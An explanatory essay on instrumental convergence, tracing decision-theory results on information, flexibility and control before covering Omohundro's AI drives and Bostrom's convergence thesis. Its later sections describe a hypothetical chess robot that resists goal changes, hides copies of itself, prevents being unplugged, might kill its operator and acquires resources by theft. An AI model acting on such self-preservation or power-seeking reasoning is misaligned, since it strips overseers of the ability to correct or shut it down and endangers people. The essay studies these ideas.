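# Instrumental convergence: why influence over the environment tends to raise expected utility

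## The claim and the ideas needed to follow it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals benefit from many of the same means. The most general of these is influence over the environment, because an agent that can bring about a wider range of results is more likely to be able to get the one it wants.

Money is the usual everyday example. Someone who wants to sail round the world and someone who wants to found a village school can both do more with money than without it, even if neither values it for its own sake. Good health helps both plans too. Physical restraint would wreck both, which is why *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) uses it as the opposite of having money. John Rawls made a similar observation in political philosophy when he counted income and wealth among what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's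 *Original Position* calls the "all-purpose means" that people need to pursue their interests.

The idea now comes up mostly in discussions of advanced AI. Developers may not know what goals an AI system will end up with, but if the same means serve most goals, they could still predict some of its behaviour, provided it is reasonably good at choosing means to its ends. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, presents this as the idea's main attraction. How much anyone can predict this way is disputed, and the dispute is hard to follow without a few terms from decision theory, the formal study of choice.

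### Agents, environments and goals

An agent is a system that chooses actions in order to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A person is an agent, and so is a robot that looks for empty cans to recycle. The environment is everything outside the agent, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines as anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily. By that rule, a robot's motors are part of its environment, and so are a person's muscles and skeleton. Good health then counts as influence over the environment, because part of being healthy is having a body that does what you decide.

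A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps achieve a final goal. Money is a final goal for a miser but an instrumental one for the sailor and the school-founder. A convergent instrumental goal, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's usage, is one that serves a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations.

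### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a way things can turn out, described in as much detail as the agent cares about. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. The agent need not be selfish. A parent who would die to save a child has a utility function that gives a higher number to the outcome where only the child survives than to the one where only the parent does.

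Agents rarely get to choose outcomes directly. They choose acts, and an act usually leaves several outcomes possible. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the expected utility of a lottery is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the formula with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella keeps the walker dry but encumbered. This has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so its expected utility is also 5. Without the umbrella, getting wet in the rain has a utility of 0, and walking dry and unencumbered has a utility of 10. The expected utility of leaving it at home is therefore 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. An expected-utility maximiser, an agent that always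 chooses an act with the highest expected utility, takes the umbrella.

The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same way. But taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Adding the same amount to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility. With finitely many outcomes, any utility function can therefore be rescaled to fit between 0 and 1. The original umbrella utilities become 0, 0.5 and 1.

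Tarsney acknowledges assuming that agents maximise expected utility. This assumption concerns how an agent pursues its final goals and does not limit what those goals are.

### Policies and influence

A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation, so unlike a single action, it can depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the walker can wait at the door until it is clear whether it will rain. The walker can then adopt a new policy of taking the umbrella if it rains and leaving it if it does not. This policy yields "dry but encumbered" with probability 0.6 and "dry and unencumbered" with probability 0.4, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The two old policies, taking the umbrella or leaving it whatever the weather, are still available.

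In a given situation, each policy produces one lottery over outcomes. The policies open to an agent therefore produce a set of lotteries, and influence is the range of that set. Waiting at the door gives the walker more influence over the walk because it adds a lottery that no policy could produce before. Much of the literature uses "power" in the same sense. Tarsney defines it as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. The simplest way to make "wider" exact is by inclusion, so that one situation gives at least as much power as another if it makes available every lottery that the other does.

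"Power" as defined here does not imply power over other people, although the everyday word suggests it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so deferential that the group would accept any topping that any member proposed. Each friend then has complete influence over the order, and none has it at the others' expense. When people want different things and will not defer, one agent's influence reduces another's, but this conflict comes from the situation rather than from the definition of power.

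### A larger set is never worse

The basic result is short. Let S and T be two sets of lotteries, with every lottery in S also in T. Then, for any utility function,

the highest expected utility in S ≤ the highest expected utility in T.

The proof takes two lines.

1. Let s be a lottery with the highest expected utility in S.
2. Since s is also in T, the best lottery in T has at least the expected utility of s.

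Adding lotteries to a set "can't reduce the maximum expected utility" that the set contains, as Tarsney notes as part of a longer proof. This result assumes very little about the agent. It holds for the sailor, the school-founder and the miser, and for an agent whose goals no human would recognise as goals.

This result is also weak, because it shows only that having more lotteries to choose from makes expected utility at least as high as before. Expected utility stays the same whenever the extra lotteries are no better than the best of the old ones. For example, someone who wants only tea gains nothing when a café adds coffee to the menu. Showing that more influence actually raises expected utility, and by how much, requires assumptions about which goals the agent might have.

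### One outcome now or a choice of three later

For example, an agent can either fix outcome A now or wait and choose among outcomes B, C and D later. Waiting carries no penalty, and the agent will get whichever outcome it picks.

Nobody knows what the agent wants, so we can represent its goal by drawing the utility of each outcome independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. Every value in that range is then equally likely, and knowing the utility of one outcome doesn't help predict the others. One draw might give A 0.6, B 0.2, C 0.9 and D 0.5. An agent with this goal keeps the choice and later picks C. Another draw might give A 0.8, B 0.3, C 0.7 and D 0.1, in which case the agent takes A at once. Tarsney notes that these assumptions make it possible to calculate the probability of any choice.

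Outcome A is worth 1/2 on average, which is just the average of a uniform draw. The later choice is worth the best of three draws. The best of three lies below some level x only if all three do, and the probability of that is x × x × x = x³. So the best of the three falls below one half only one time in eight. The probability density is the derivative, 3x², and the average works out as

∫₀¹ x · 3x² dx = 3/4.

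You can see this without calculus. Three random points cut the stretch from 0 to 1 into four gaps, each with an average length of 1/4. The highest point has three gaps below it, so its average position is 3/4.

A randomly drawn goal favours keeping the choice whenever B, C or D has the highest of the four utilities. Ties have probability zero and the distribution is symmetric across the four outcomes, so each outcome has a 1/4 chance of having the highest utility. The probability that the agent prefers to keep the choice is therefore 3/4, as before.

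The two figures match because the distribution is uniform. A uniform draw falls below a given level m with probability m, so the chance that A falls below the best of the other three is the average value of that best. Under other distributions, the two figures can differ. Squaring every utility, for instance, makes most outcomes rather poor by most goals' standards, and lowers the average value of A to 1/3 and that of the later choice to 3/5. The probability of favouring the choice stays at 3/4, because squaring does not change which of four positive numbers is the largest.

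Independence between the draws matters more. Suppose B, C and D are the same cup of tea in three slightly different cups, and hardly any goal distinguishes them. The three draws are then strongly correlated, so the best of them is barely better than any one of them, and both figures fall back towards 1/2. An agent benefits from having options that differ in ways that might matter to its goal, and adding many near-copies helps very little.

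With n outcomes to choose from later and uniform independent draws, the same arguments give n/(n + 1) for both the average value and the probability. Nine outcomes give 9/10, and ninety-nine give 99/100. Turner and colleagues use the first two values, 1/2 and 2/3, in a worked example. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* applies similar reasoning to an agent that can take today's prize or wait for one of the other prizes offered later. Today's prize has an even chance of beating any particular rival, but a much smaller chance of beating all of them.

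The benefit of each additional option shrinks quickly. Going from one option to two adds 1/6 to the average value, going from two to three adds 1/12, and going from nine to ten adds 1/110. An agent that already has ninety-nine options can gain at most 1/100 on average, however many more it gets. At least in this simple setting, the incentive to gain more influence is strongest for agents that have very little of it.

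### What the inequality assumes

The inequality does not apply to this example, because outcome A is not among the three that the agent can choose later, so neither set of options contains the other. For a quarter of goals, keeping the choice is a mistake. Agents with those goals lose 0.2 on average by keeping it, which is less than the average gain of 0.4 for agents with the other goals.

If the agent can also pick A later, no goal favours giving up the later choice. That choice is now among four outcomes and is worth 4/5 on average. Three quarters of goals strictly favour keeping it, and the rest are indifferent, since an agent that likes A best can still have it. More options are therefore at least as good for every goal, provided the old options remain available. If some of them vanish, we can say only that more options are better for most goals, and what counts as "most" depends on the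 distribution the goals are drawn from.

The extra options must also have no downsides of their own. Gallow points out that a longer menu takes more deliberation, and that having more options than other people can provoke resentment and competition. Downsides like these make every outcome on the longer menu a little worse than the same outcome on the shorter one, so the longer menu does not contain the shorter one.

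Finally, the agent has to choose well. The inequality compares the best lottery in one set with the best in the other, and an agent that cannot find the best lottery may not benefit from having it available. If the agent in the example would pick blindly among B, C and D, the later choice is worth 1/2 on average, the same as A. Extra options can even make an agent worse off. If an agent is sure to get an outcome worth 0.8, and someone adds an outcome worth 0.2, picking between them by coin toss lowers its average to 0.5. The advantage of waiting also disappears if the agent's goals change before it chooses and the new goals are unrelated to its present ones, because the later pick is then no better than a blind one by its present goals.

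### Useful, pursued, and pursued to a dangerous degree

Everything so far concerns what an agent stands to gain from having more influence. Arguments about AI need to say what agents will do, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

- Influence is useful: having more of it would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
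- Agents will pursue influence: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek it, even after allowing for what it costs, the risk of failure and the other things they value.
- Agents will pursue influence to a dangerous degree: they are likely to seek so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future.

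## Before AI safety, 1956 to 2005: the value of information, flexibility and control

The claim that influence is useful is much older than the other two. By 2005, statisticians, economists and researchers studying control in animals and machines had worked out most of the argument for it, though none of them was writing about dangerous AI. Tarsney lists information and keeping one's options open among the convergent instrumental goals that writers on AI have since proposed. The proofs that these two are useful predate those writings by decades.

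### Free information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a three-page note proving that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers an agent's expected utility. He was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on everything they know to one based only on who the jockey is. Each probability is correct relative to its own evidence, so it is not obvious why the first is a better guide. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of Good's answer in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage's 1954 book on statistics.

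Suppose an agent has several acts to choose from and several hypotheses about the world. Write P(Hᵢ) for the probability of hypothesis i, and uᵢⱼ for the utility of act j if hypothesis i is true. Before choosing, the agent can run a free experiment with possible results E₁, E₂ and so on. Now define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

This is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the result is Eₖ. The proof then takes three steps.

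1. An agent that doesn't look has to take the same act whatever the result would have been, so the best it can get is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).
2. An agent that looks can take the best act for each result, so it gets Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).
3. Let j* be the best act for the agent that doesn't look. For each result k, the best act is at least as good as j*, so maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ f(j*, k). Adding this up over all the results shows that looking is at least as good as not looking.

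Looking is strictly better unless one act is best whatever the result. The theorem is the earlier inequality about larger sets, applied to policies. Looking adds policies that depend on the result, and the agent can still ignore the result.

For example, a coin under a cup is equally likely to show heads or tails, and a right guess pays 10. With no signal, either guess is worth 5 on average. Suppose the guesser first sees a signal that is right 80% of the time. The table gives f for each guess and signal.

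| | Signal: heads | Signal: tails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess heads | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Guess tails | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Best guess for each signal | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The signal raises the value of the bet from 5 to 8, and a perfect signal would raise it to 10. But if the coin is already 90% likely to show heads, the 80% signal is worthless. Even when it points to tails, heads is still about 69% likely, so the agent guesses heads either way and the bet is worth 9. A perfect signal would still raise that to 10.

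The proof holds whatever the utilities represent, so free information never lowers expected utility, whatever the agent's final goal. That makes it one of the best candidates for a convergent instrumental goal. But a particular piece of information raises expected utility only for agents whose choice it might change, so someone whose utility doesn't depend on the coin gains nothing from the signal.

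### What "free" has to mean

Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that looking is "free" only if it takes no time and means missing no opportunities, as well as costing no money. Looking also has to leave the world as it was. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms gives the example of a film in which Lou Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello is sure that it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but that test used up the match.

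The agent must also expect to learn correctly and then choose well. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst act. In the coin bet, this person gets 5 on average with no signal, 2 with the 80% signal and nothing with a perfect one.

Good's theorem also depends on which decision theory the agent follows. In Newcomb's problem, a clear box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a fairly reliable predictor expected you to take only the opaque one. Otherwise the opaque box is empty. Evidential decision theory rates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had chosen it, so it recommends taking only the opaque box. Suppose you can look inside the opaque box first, for free. Whatever you saw, you would take both boxes, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms explains that an agent following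 this theory would therefore turn down the free look.

Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample. A clock has a single hand and 60 unmarked positions, and a glance narrows the hand's position to three neighbouring ones. You can spend 60 cents on a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, or on one that pays $1 if it is odd. Before looking, each bet is worth 50 cents on average, so you buy neither. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves you with 52, 53 and 54. Two of those are even, so you buy the bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, you buy the bet on odd and lose. You know in advance that looking will lead you to buy a losing bet, so you should not look. The example only works if people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, which philosophers dispute.

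According to Wheeler, the traditional response to apparent exceptions is that they all involve a hidden cost of learning. Schwarz disagrees in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calling the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false". Most agents will face the ordinary costs of gathering information far more often than exceptions involving predictors or unmarked clocks.

### Putting off a decision

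Information only helps an agent that can still act on it. Economists worked out what this implies for irreversible decisions in two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*. One of Henry's examples was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

In a simplified version with invented numbers, a town can build a road through a forest, and the road is worth 6 for certain. The forest is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing, and the town will find out which next year. The forest is worth 5 on average, so a planner who decides now builds the road and gets 6. A planner who waits can keep the forest if it proves to be worth 10 and build the road if it doesn't, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Waiting gains 2 on average, so it is better as long as the year's delay loses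 less than that. Both planners care only about the average, so the gain doesn't depend on fear of risk.

Economists call this gain quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision. In the example, the town needs both flexibility and information to gain the 2. If it could wait but would learn nothing, it would build the road next year and get the same 6. If it built the road now and learned the forest's value later, it would be too late to use the information.

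Economists later found a similar option value in business investment, and *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two ideas relate. The advice to hold back is most reliable for all-or-nothing decisions like the town's. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the advice fails for people who strongly dislike variation between periods, for whom a plentiful year does little to make up for a lean one. The advice holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

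### Not knowing what you will want

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. In his model, a menu is at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and two menus combined can be strictly better than either one alone. Someone with fixed tastes who judged menus only by their best item would never find the combination strictly better than both menus, because its best item is already on one of them.

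Kreps proved that people with such preferences, given one further consistency condition, choose as if they were unsure of their own future tastes. Sadowski writes the value of a menu M in essentially this form:

V(M) = Σₛ μ(s) × (the highest utility on the menu under taste s).

Here μ(s) is the weight the person gives to having taste s later. Suppose you are equally likely to want fish or steak tomorrow, and getting the one you want is worth 1 and the other 0. A menu with only fish or only steak is worth 1/2, and a menu with both is worth 1.

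The one-or-three example uses the same calculation, but averages over randomly drawn goals instead of future tastes. Fixing A was worth 1/2, and keeping the choice among B, C and D was worth 3/4. Kreps's diner doesn't know what they will want, so they have a reason to prefer the longer menu. In the one-or-three example, the observer doesn't know what the agent wants, but the agent itself may know. The average shows how much a typical agent would gain from keeping its options open, but it doesn't give every agent a reason to do so.

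John Rawls had relied on ignorance about goals a few years earlier, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing their place in it or their own plan of life. To compare sets of rules, they need some idea of what would be good for them. Rawls proposed that they judge the rules by the all-purpose means mentioned earlier, which he called primary goods. Besides income and wealth, these include rights and liberties, opportunities and the social conditions for self-respect.

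Rawls accepted that some people would not want more of these goods, perhaps for religious reasons, but argued that nobody would have to take them. This is the earlier condition that the old options must remain available. A monk can give away money he doesn't want, but if he wants to live in a society where nobody has much money, giving away his own won't achieve that.

### Control and the number of responses

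Collecting information and keeping options open both help an agent cope with a world it can't fully predict. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out how many responses an agent needs to cope with such a world. He describes a game in which the environment produces a disturbance, a regulator responds, and the disturbance and response together determine the outcome. The regulator's task is to keep the outcome among a few acceptable ones, much as a body keeps its temperature within a narrow range in any weather.

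Ashby assumed that if the regulator always gives the same response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can therefore produce a given outcome for at most one disturbance, so c possible responses can produce it for at most c disturbances. With r possible disturbances, the number of different outcomes then can't be lower than r/c.

A pointer sits on a dial with twelve positions, numbered 0 to 11. A disturbance pushes it forward from 0 by anything from 0 to 11 notches, and the regulator can turn it back by 0, 1, 2 or 3. With 12 disturbances and 4 responses, there must be at least 12/4 = 3 outcomes. The regulator can achieve this minimum by turning the pointer back to 0, 4 or 8. If the disturbances never exceed 3 notches, there are only four of them, and the regulator can return the pointer to 0 every time.

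This is the law of requisite variety, which Ashby shortened to "variety can destroy variety". Variety here means the number of distinct possibilities. Ashby usually measured it in logarithms, which turns the division into a subtraction. For the dial, log₂ 12 − log₂ 4 = log₂ 3, or 3.58 − 2 = 1.58 bits.

An agent that wants to guarantee one outcome can therefore acquire more responses or reduce the number of disturbances. On the dial, it would need twelve responses for the original twelve disturbances, but only four if it reduced the disturbances to four. Some disturbances are other people's actions, and reducing those means limiting what people can do.

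Ashby also argued that control may depend on regulation. If a regulator can hold the outcome at any target despite the disturbances, whoever sets the target controls the outcome. Being able to hold any of several targets can take more responses than holding only one. On the dial with four disturbances, four responses are enough to hold the pointer at 0. To hold it at whichever of 0 or 1 is the target, the regulator must also be able to push the pointer forward one notch when there has been no disturbance.

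The r/c minimum isn't always achievable, and it changes if the environment absorbs some of the disturbances itself. If each response gives the same outcome for three disturbances, the minimum on the dial falls from 3 to 1, so four responses might be enough for all twelve. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry on the Principia Cybernetica website, gives the example of a bacterium that can only speed up or slow down its random movements, which is usually enough to find food and avoid poisons in quite a complex environment. More responses are useful only where the existing ones and the environment together can't deal with the disturbances.

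### Why fewer reactions make planning easier

A simpler environment is also easier to plan for. Suppose a planner has time for 60 evaluations, each testing one plan against one possible reaction from the environment. If there are six possible reactions, each plan takes six evaluations, so the planner can compare 10 plans, whereas it can compare 60 if there is only one possible reaction. If plan values are uniform between 0 and 1, the earlier n/(n + 1) formula gives the best plan found an average value of 10/11, or about 0.91, in the first case and 60/61, or about 0.98, in the second.

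This comparison probably understates the benefit, because it gives plans the same spread of values in both cases. Suppose instead that a plan's values against the six reactions are independent and uniformly distributed. When all six reactions are equally likely, most plans average near 0.5, and the best of ten is worth only about 0.68.

The planner can narrow down the possible reactions by learning which one to expect, the kind of benefit Good described, or by making the others impossible. Either way, this helps only if at least one plan works under the reaction that remains.

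### Empowerment

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed a way to measure an agent's influence without referring to its goals. In *Empowerment*, they started from examples such as money, social status and the board game Othello, where a player with more possible moves tends to be in a better position. They treated the link between an agent's actions and its sensors as a communication channel, and measured influence by how much information the agent could send through it.

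Let A be a sequence of n actions and S the sensor reading at the end of it. The mutual information I(A; S) is the number of bits that the reading gives, on average, about which actions the agent took. Empowerment is the channel capacity, which is the highest value of this that any way of choosing the actions can achieve:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same sensor reading has an empowerment of zero. If the result of every action sequence is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

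In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv calculated empowerment for an agent on a square grid that can stay put or move one step in any of four directions, and can sense its position. From an open cell, it can reach five cells in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. In a corner, walls block two of the moves, so it can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. With two steps on an open grid, it can reach 13 cells, and its empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits.

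They also placed a box on an open grid and let the agent take five steps. Without the box, the agent could reach 61 cells, which gave it an empowerment of 5.93 bits. A box it couldn't move got in the way and reduced empowerment near the box to as little as 5.86 bits. A box it could push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could now choose the box's final position as well as its own. If the agent couldn't sense the box, being able to push it added nothing, because empowerment only counts influence that the agent can perceive.

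Because empowerment leaves out goals, it can't distinguish useful influence from useless influence. Klyubin and colleagues consider an animal living in total darkness that can produce a flash its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful. In the one-or-three example, an agent committed to A has zero empowerment, and an agent choosing among B, C and D has 1.58 bits. The second agent still has 1.58 bits if B, C and D are the tea in three slightly different cups, provided it can tell the cups apart. Empowerment also favours keeping the three-way choice even for the quarter of goals that A would serve better. Turner and colleagues later defined power as an average over goals instead.

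Klyubin and colleagues summarised their proposal as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They hypothesised that empowerment might help living things survive and might speed up evolution. An agent built to maximise empowerment seeks influence because its designers made that its goal, so the grid experiments don't show that agents with other goals would seek it too.

### When more options hurt

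Comparing options takes time and effort. Suppose the options have uniform, independent values as before, and examining each one subtracts 0.01 from the agent's payoff. An agent that examines n of them gets n/(n + 1) − 0.01n on average. This is highest at nine options, where it is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. Examining 99 options would reduce the average to zero. But an agent offered 99 options can examine nine and ignore the rest, so the effort of examining options limits the value of extra ones without making it negative. Extra options do harm if the agent has to deal with all of them before it can act, or if they make the good ones harder to find.

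Temptation can make an extra option harmful. Someone who wants to eat salad tonight may choose a restaurant that doesn't serve chips because they doubt they could resist ordering them. If salad is worth 1 to them now, chips are worth nothing, and they would give in half the time, adding chips to the menu lowers its value from 1 to 1/2. Kreps's model rules this out because adding options never makes a menu worse in it. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extended the model to allow for people who sometimes prefer to commit themselves by limiting their options.

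Other people's reactions can also make an option harmful, even for an agent with perfect self-control and unlimited time to think. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about bargaining and war in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Imagine an army defending a position with a bridge behind it. If the enemy stays away, the army gets a payoff of 10. If the enemy attacks, the army gets 4 by retreating across the bridge and 2 by fighting. The enemy wants the position but would rather stay away than face a fight. It can see that the army would retreat, so it attacks and the army gets 4. If the army burns the bridge first, it would have to fight if attacked, so the enemy stays away and the army gets 10.

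This doesn't contradict the basic inequality, which compares sets of lotteries rather than lists of acts. With the bridge standing, the army has more acts available, but none of them makes the enemy stay away. Burning the bridge achieves an outcome the army couldn't get before, so an army that can choose whether to burn it has more influence than one that can't. But the enemy has to notice. If the army burns the bridge in secret, the enemy attacks anyway and the army has to fight, for a payoff of 2.

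## 2007 to 2014: Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The economists and statisticians were mostly writing about people. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software, asked what a machine would do if it followed the same logic more consistently than people do. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he predicted four tendencies: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity, meaning the search for new ways to raise utility. *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume early the next year, revised the list and defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Builders can override a drive by giving the machine a goal that conflicts with it, but Omohundro warns in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007) that this has an economic cost.

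### The chess machine

Omohundro's main example is a robot whose utility is the number of chess games it wins. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, Omohundro (2009) assumes only that the robot takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, so it could run on a neural network or a theorem prover.

Such a robot has a reason to improve itself, because rewriting its search algorithm takes time once and helps in every later game. Suppose it has 1,000 hours left and wins 10 games an hour. If it spends 100 hours on a rewrite that raises its rate to 12.5 wins an hour, it wins 900 × 12.5 = 11,250 games instead of 10,000. With only 400 hours left, the rewrite would cut its total from 4,000 to 3,750. The rewrite increases the total only if the robot has more than 500 hours left, so this drive is strongest in agents that expect to operate for a long time.

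Omohundro doubted that builders could stop a capable machine from improving itself. It would treat any barrier as a problem to solve, and if they made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second machine to run the improved version. This is hard to reconcile with his definition, which says that builders can counteract a drive. A machine that was also averse to building the second machine would have no reason to build it, though such a broad aversion may be hard to write.

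The robot would also look for mistakes in how it makes decisions. Omohundro once watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper for hours, and it came back every day for a month. Evolution corrects a flaw like this only after many birds have encountered the problem, whereas a machine that can inspect itself could find the flaw in advance. Omohundro thought this process would push every self-improving system towards maximising expected utility.

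Next comes the utility function itself. If someone tries to make the robot value checkers as well, it will resist, because a robot that also plays checkers wins fewer games of chess. Omohundro allows three exceptions:

- The utility function may refer to itself. A machine that values only the time during which its stored utility function reads zero does best by setting it to zero.
- Part of the utility function may take up a lot of storage and be very unlikely to matter, in which case the machine might delete it.
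- In a conflict, the machine might give itself a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it. This works like burning the bridge in Schelling's example, because it makes a costly threat believable.

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds that a machine will accept a new goal if refusing would serve its present goal less well. Suppose the robot expects 1,000 wins if people leave it alone, 600 if it accepts checkers as its new goal, and none if they switch it off. It should accept checkers if refusing has more than a 40% chance of getting it switched off.

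The robot must also keep an accurate count of its wins. If its utility is the number in an internal register, it can increase the number without playing chess. Omohundro compares this to rats that press a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres. A robot that values the games themselves gains nothing by changing the number, and it has a reason to protect the register from tampering.

The argument for self-protection is the simplest. An unplugged robot can't win any more games, so the robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reports that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this, while some people in his audiences argued angrily against it. The robot might hide copies of itself elsewhere, and if the roboticist kept trying to unplug it, it might kill him, because its utility function doesn't penalize murder.

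Finally, the robot would benefit from more computers and from money for chess books and tutors. Omohundro argues that any computation or physical action takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work), so having more of them helps with almost any goal. The robot could trade for them or steal them. A weaker machine might protect itself by scrambling its stored energy so that no other machine could use it, which would give a stronger machine a reason to trade instead of stealing.

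The robot should also use its resources efficiently, dividing them so that the last unit adds the same benefit wherever it goes. Suppose it has 100 units of memory and gives s units to searching for moves and b to a book of openings, for 10√s + 5√b wins. An even split gives about 106 wins. The best split, 80 for search and 20 for openings, gives about 112.

Omohundro concluded that the robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems project, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which only choose among legal moves and so cannot act to prevent being unplugged. Omohundro's argument requires a robot whose model of the world includes itself, its power supply and the people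 who might disconnect it.

### Any goal with any level of intelligence

The argument also depends on the robot continuing to care only about chess, however intelligent it becomes. Bostrom (2012) defends this possibility in *The Superintelligent Will* with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any final goal could belong to an agent of almost any intelligence. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is really worth wanting and come to want it. An agent could be brilliant at planning, he replies, and still lack whatever ability it takes to grasp such truths, or have other desires strong enough to override them. He accepts that the thesis has some limits. For example, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly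 wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which goals AI systems could have, not which they are likely to have. If it is true, intelligence alone is no reason to expect that a superintelligent agent would be kind enough to decline to seize resources it could use. Bostrom suggests three other bases for predicting its behaviour: its designers may succeed in giving it the goal they intended, it may inherit human goals if they copy it from a human brain, or it may pursue means that are useful for most goals.

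### Bostrom's five categories and their exceptions

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that there are several convergent instrumental goals, whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized". Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, a step that later critics dispute. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. For example, most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, but few feel an urge to do it. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the thesis to a much wider audience and kept the same five categories.

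**Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. This reason to survive doesn't apply if the goal doesn't concern the future or if someone else would pursue it just as well. A program that can copy itself may therefore have little reason to preserve any one copy. Omohundro thinks copies would usually still protect themselves, because each would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

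**Goal-content integrity.** An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later. Philosophers have since disputed whether this makes it rational for the agent to protect those goals. Bostrom repeats Omohundro's exception for the resources needed to store goals and broadens his exception for threats. An agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might also change its goals because other people care what they are, or because it wants to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

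**Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more knowledge help an agent choose well. But an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of either, and both take time and effort to acquire. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. Enhancement is most valuable to an agent with a nearly unlimited goal and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, since that might let it shape the whole future.

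**Technological perfection.** Better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent wants. Whether a technology is better depends on the agent's goals. The handloom weavers who opposed mechanical looms may have understood that the looms were efficient and would make their skills worthless. Even an AI with no serious rivals might leave a technology undeveloped if it had no use for it, cared too little about the distant future to spend resources on it, or feared that it would make the AI's own system of control less stable.

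**Resource acquisition.** Resources let an agent build things, run more computations and defend itself. Acquiring them may not be worth the effort for an agent that lacks the technology to collect or use them efficiently, and competitors may already have taken everything a latecomer could reach. Bostrom adds that nobody yet understands how uncertainty about powerful rivals would change an agent's reasons to acquire resources.

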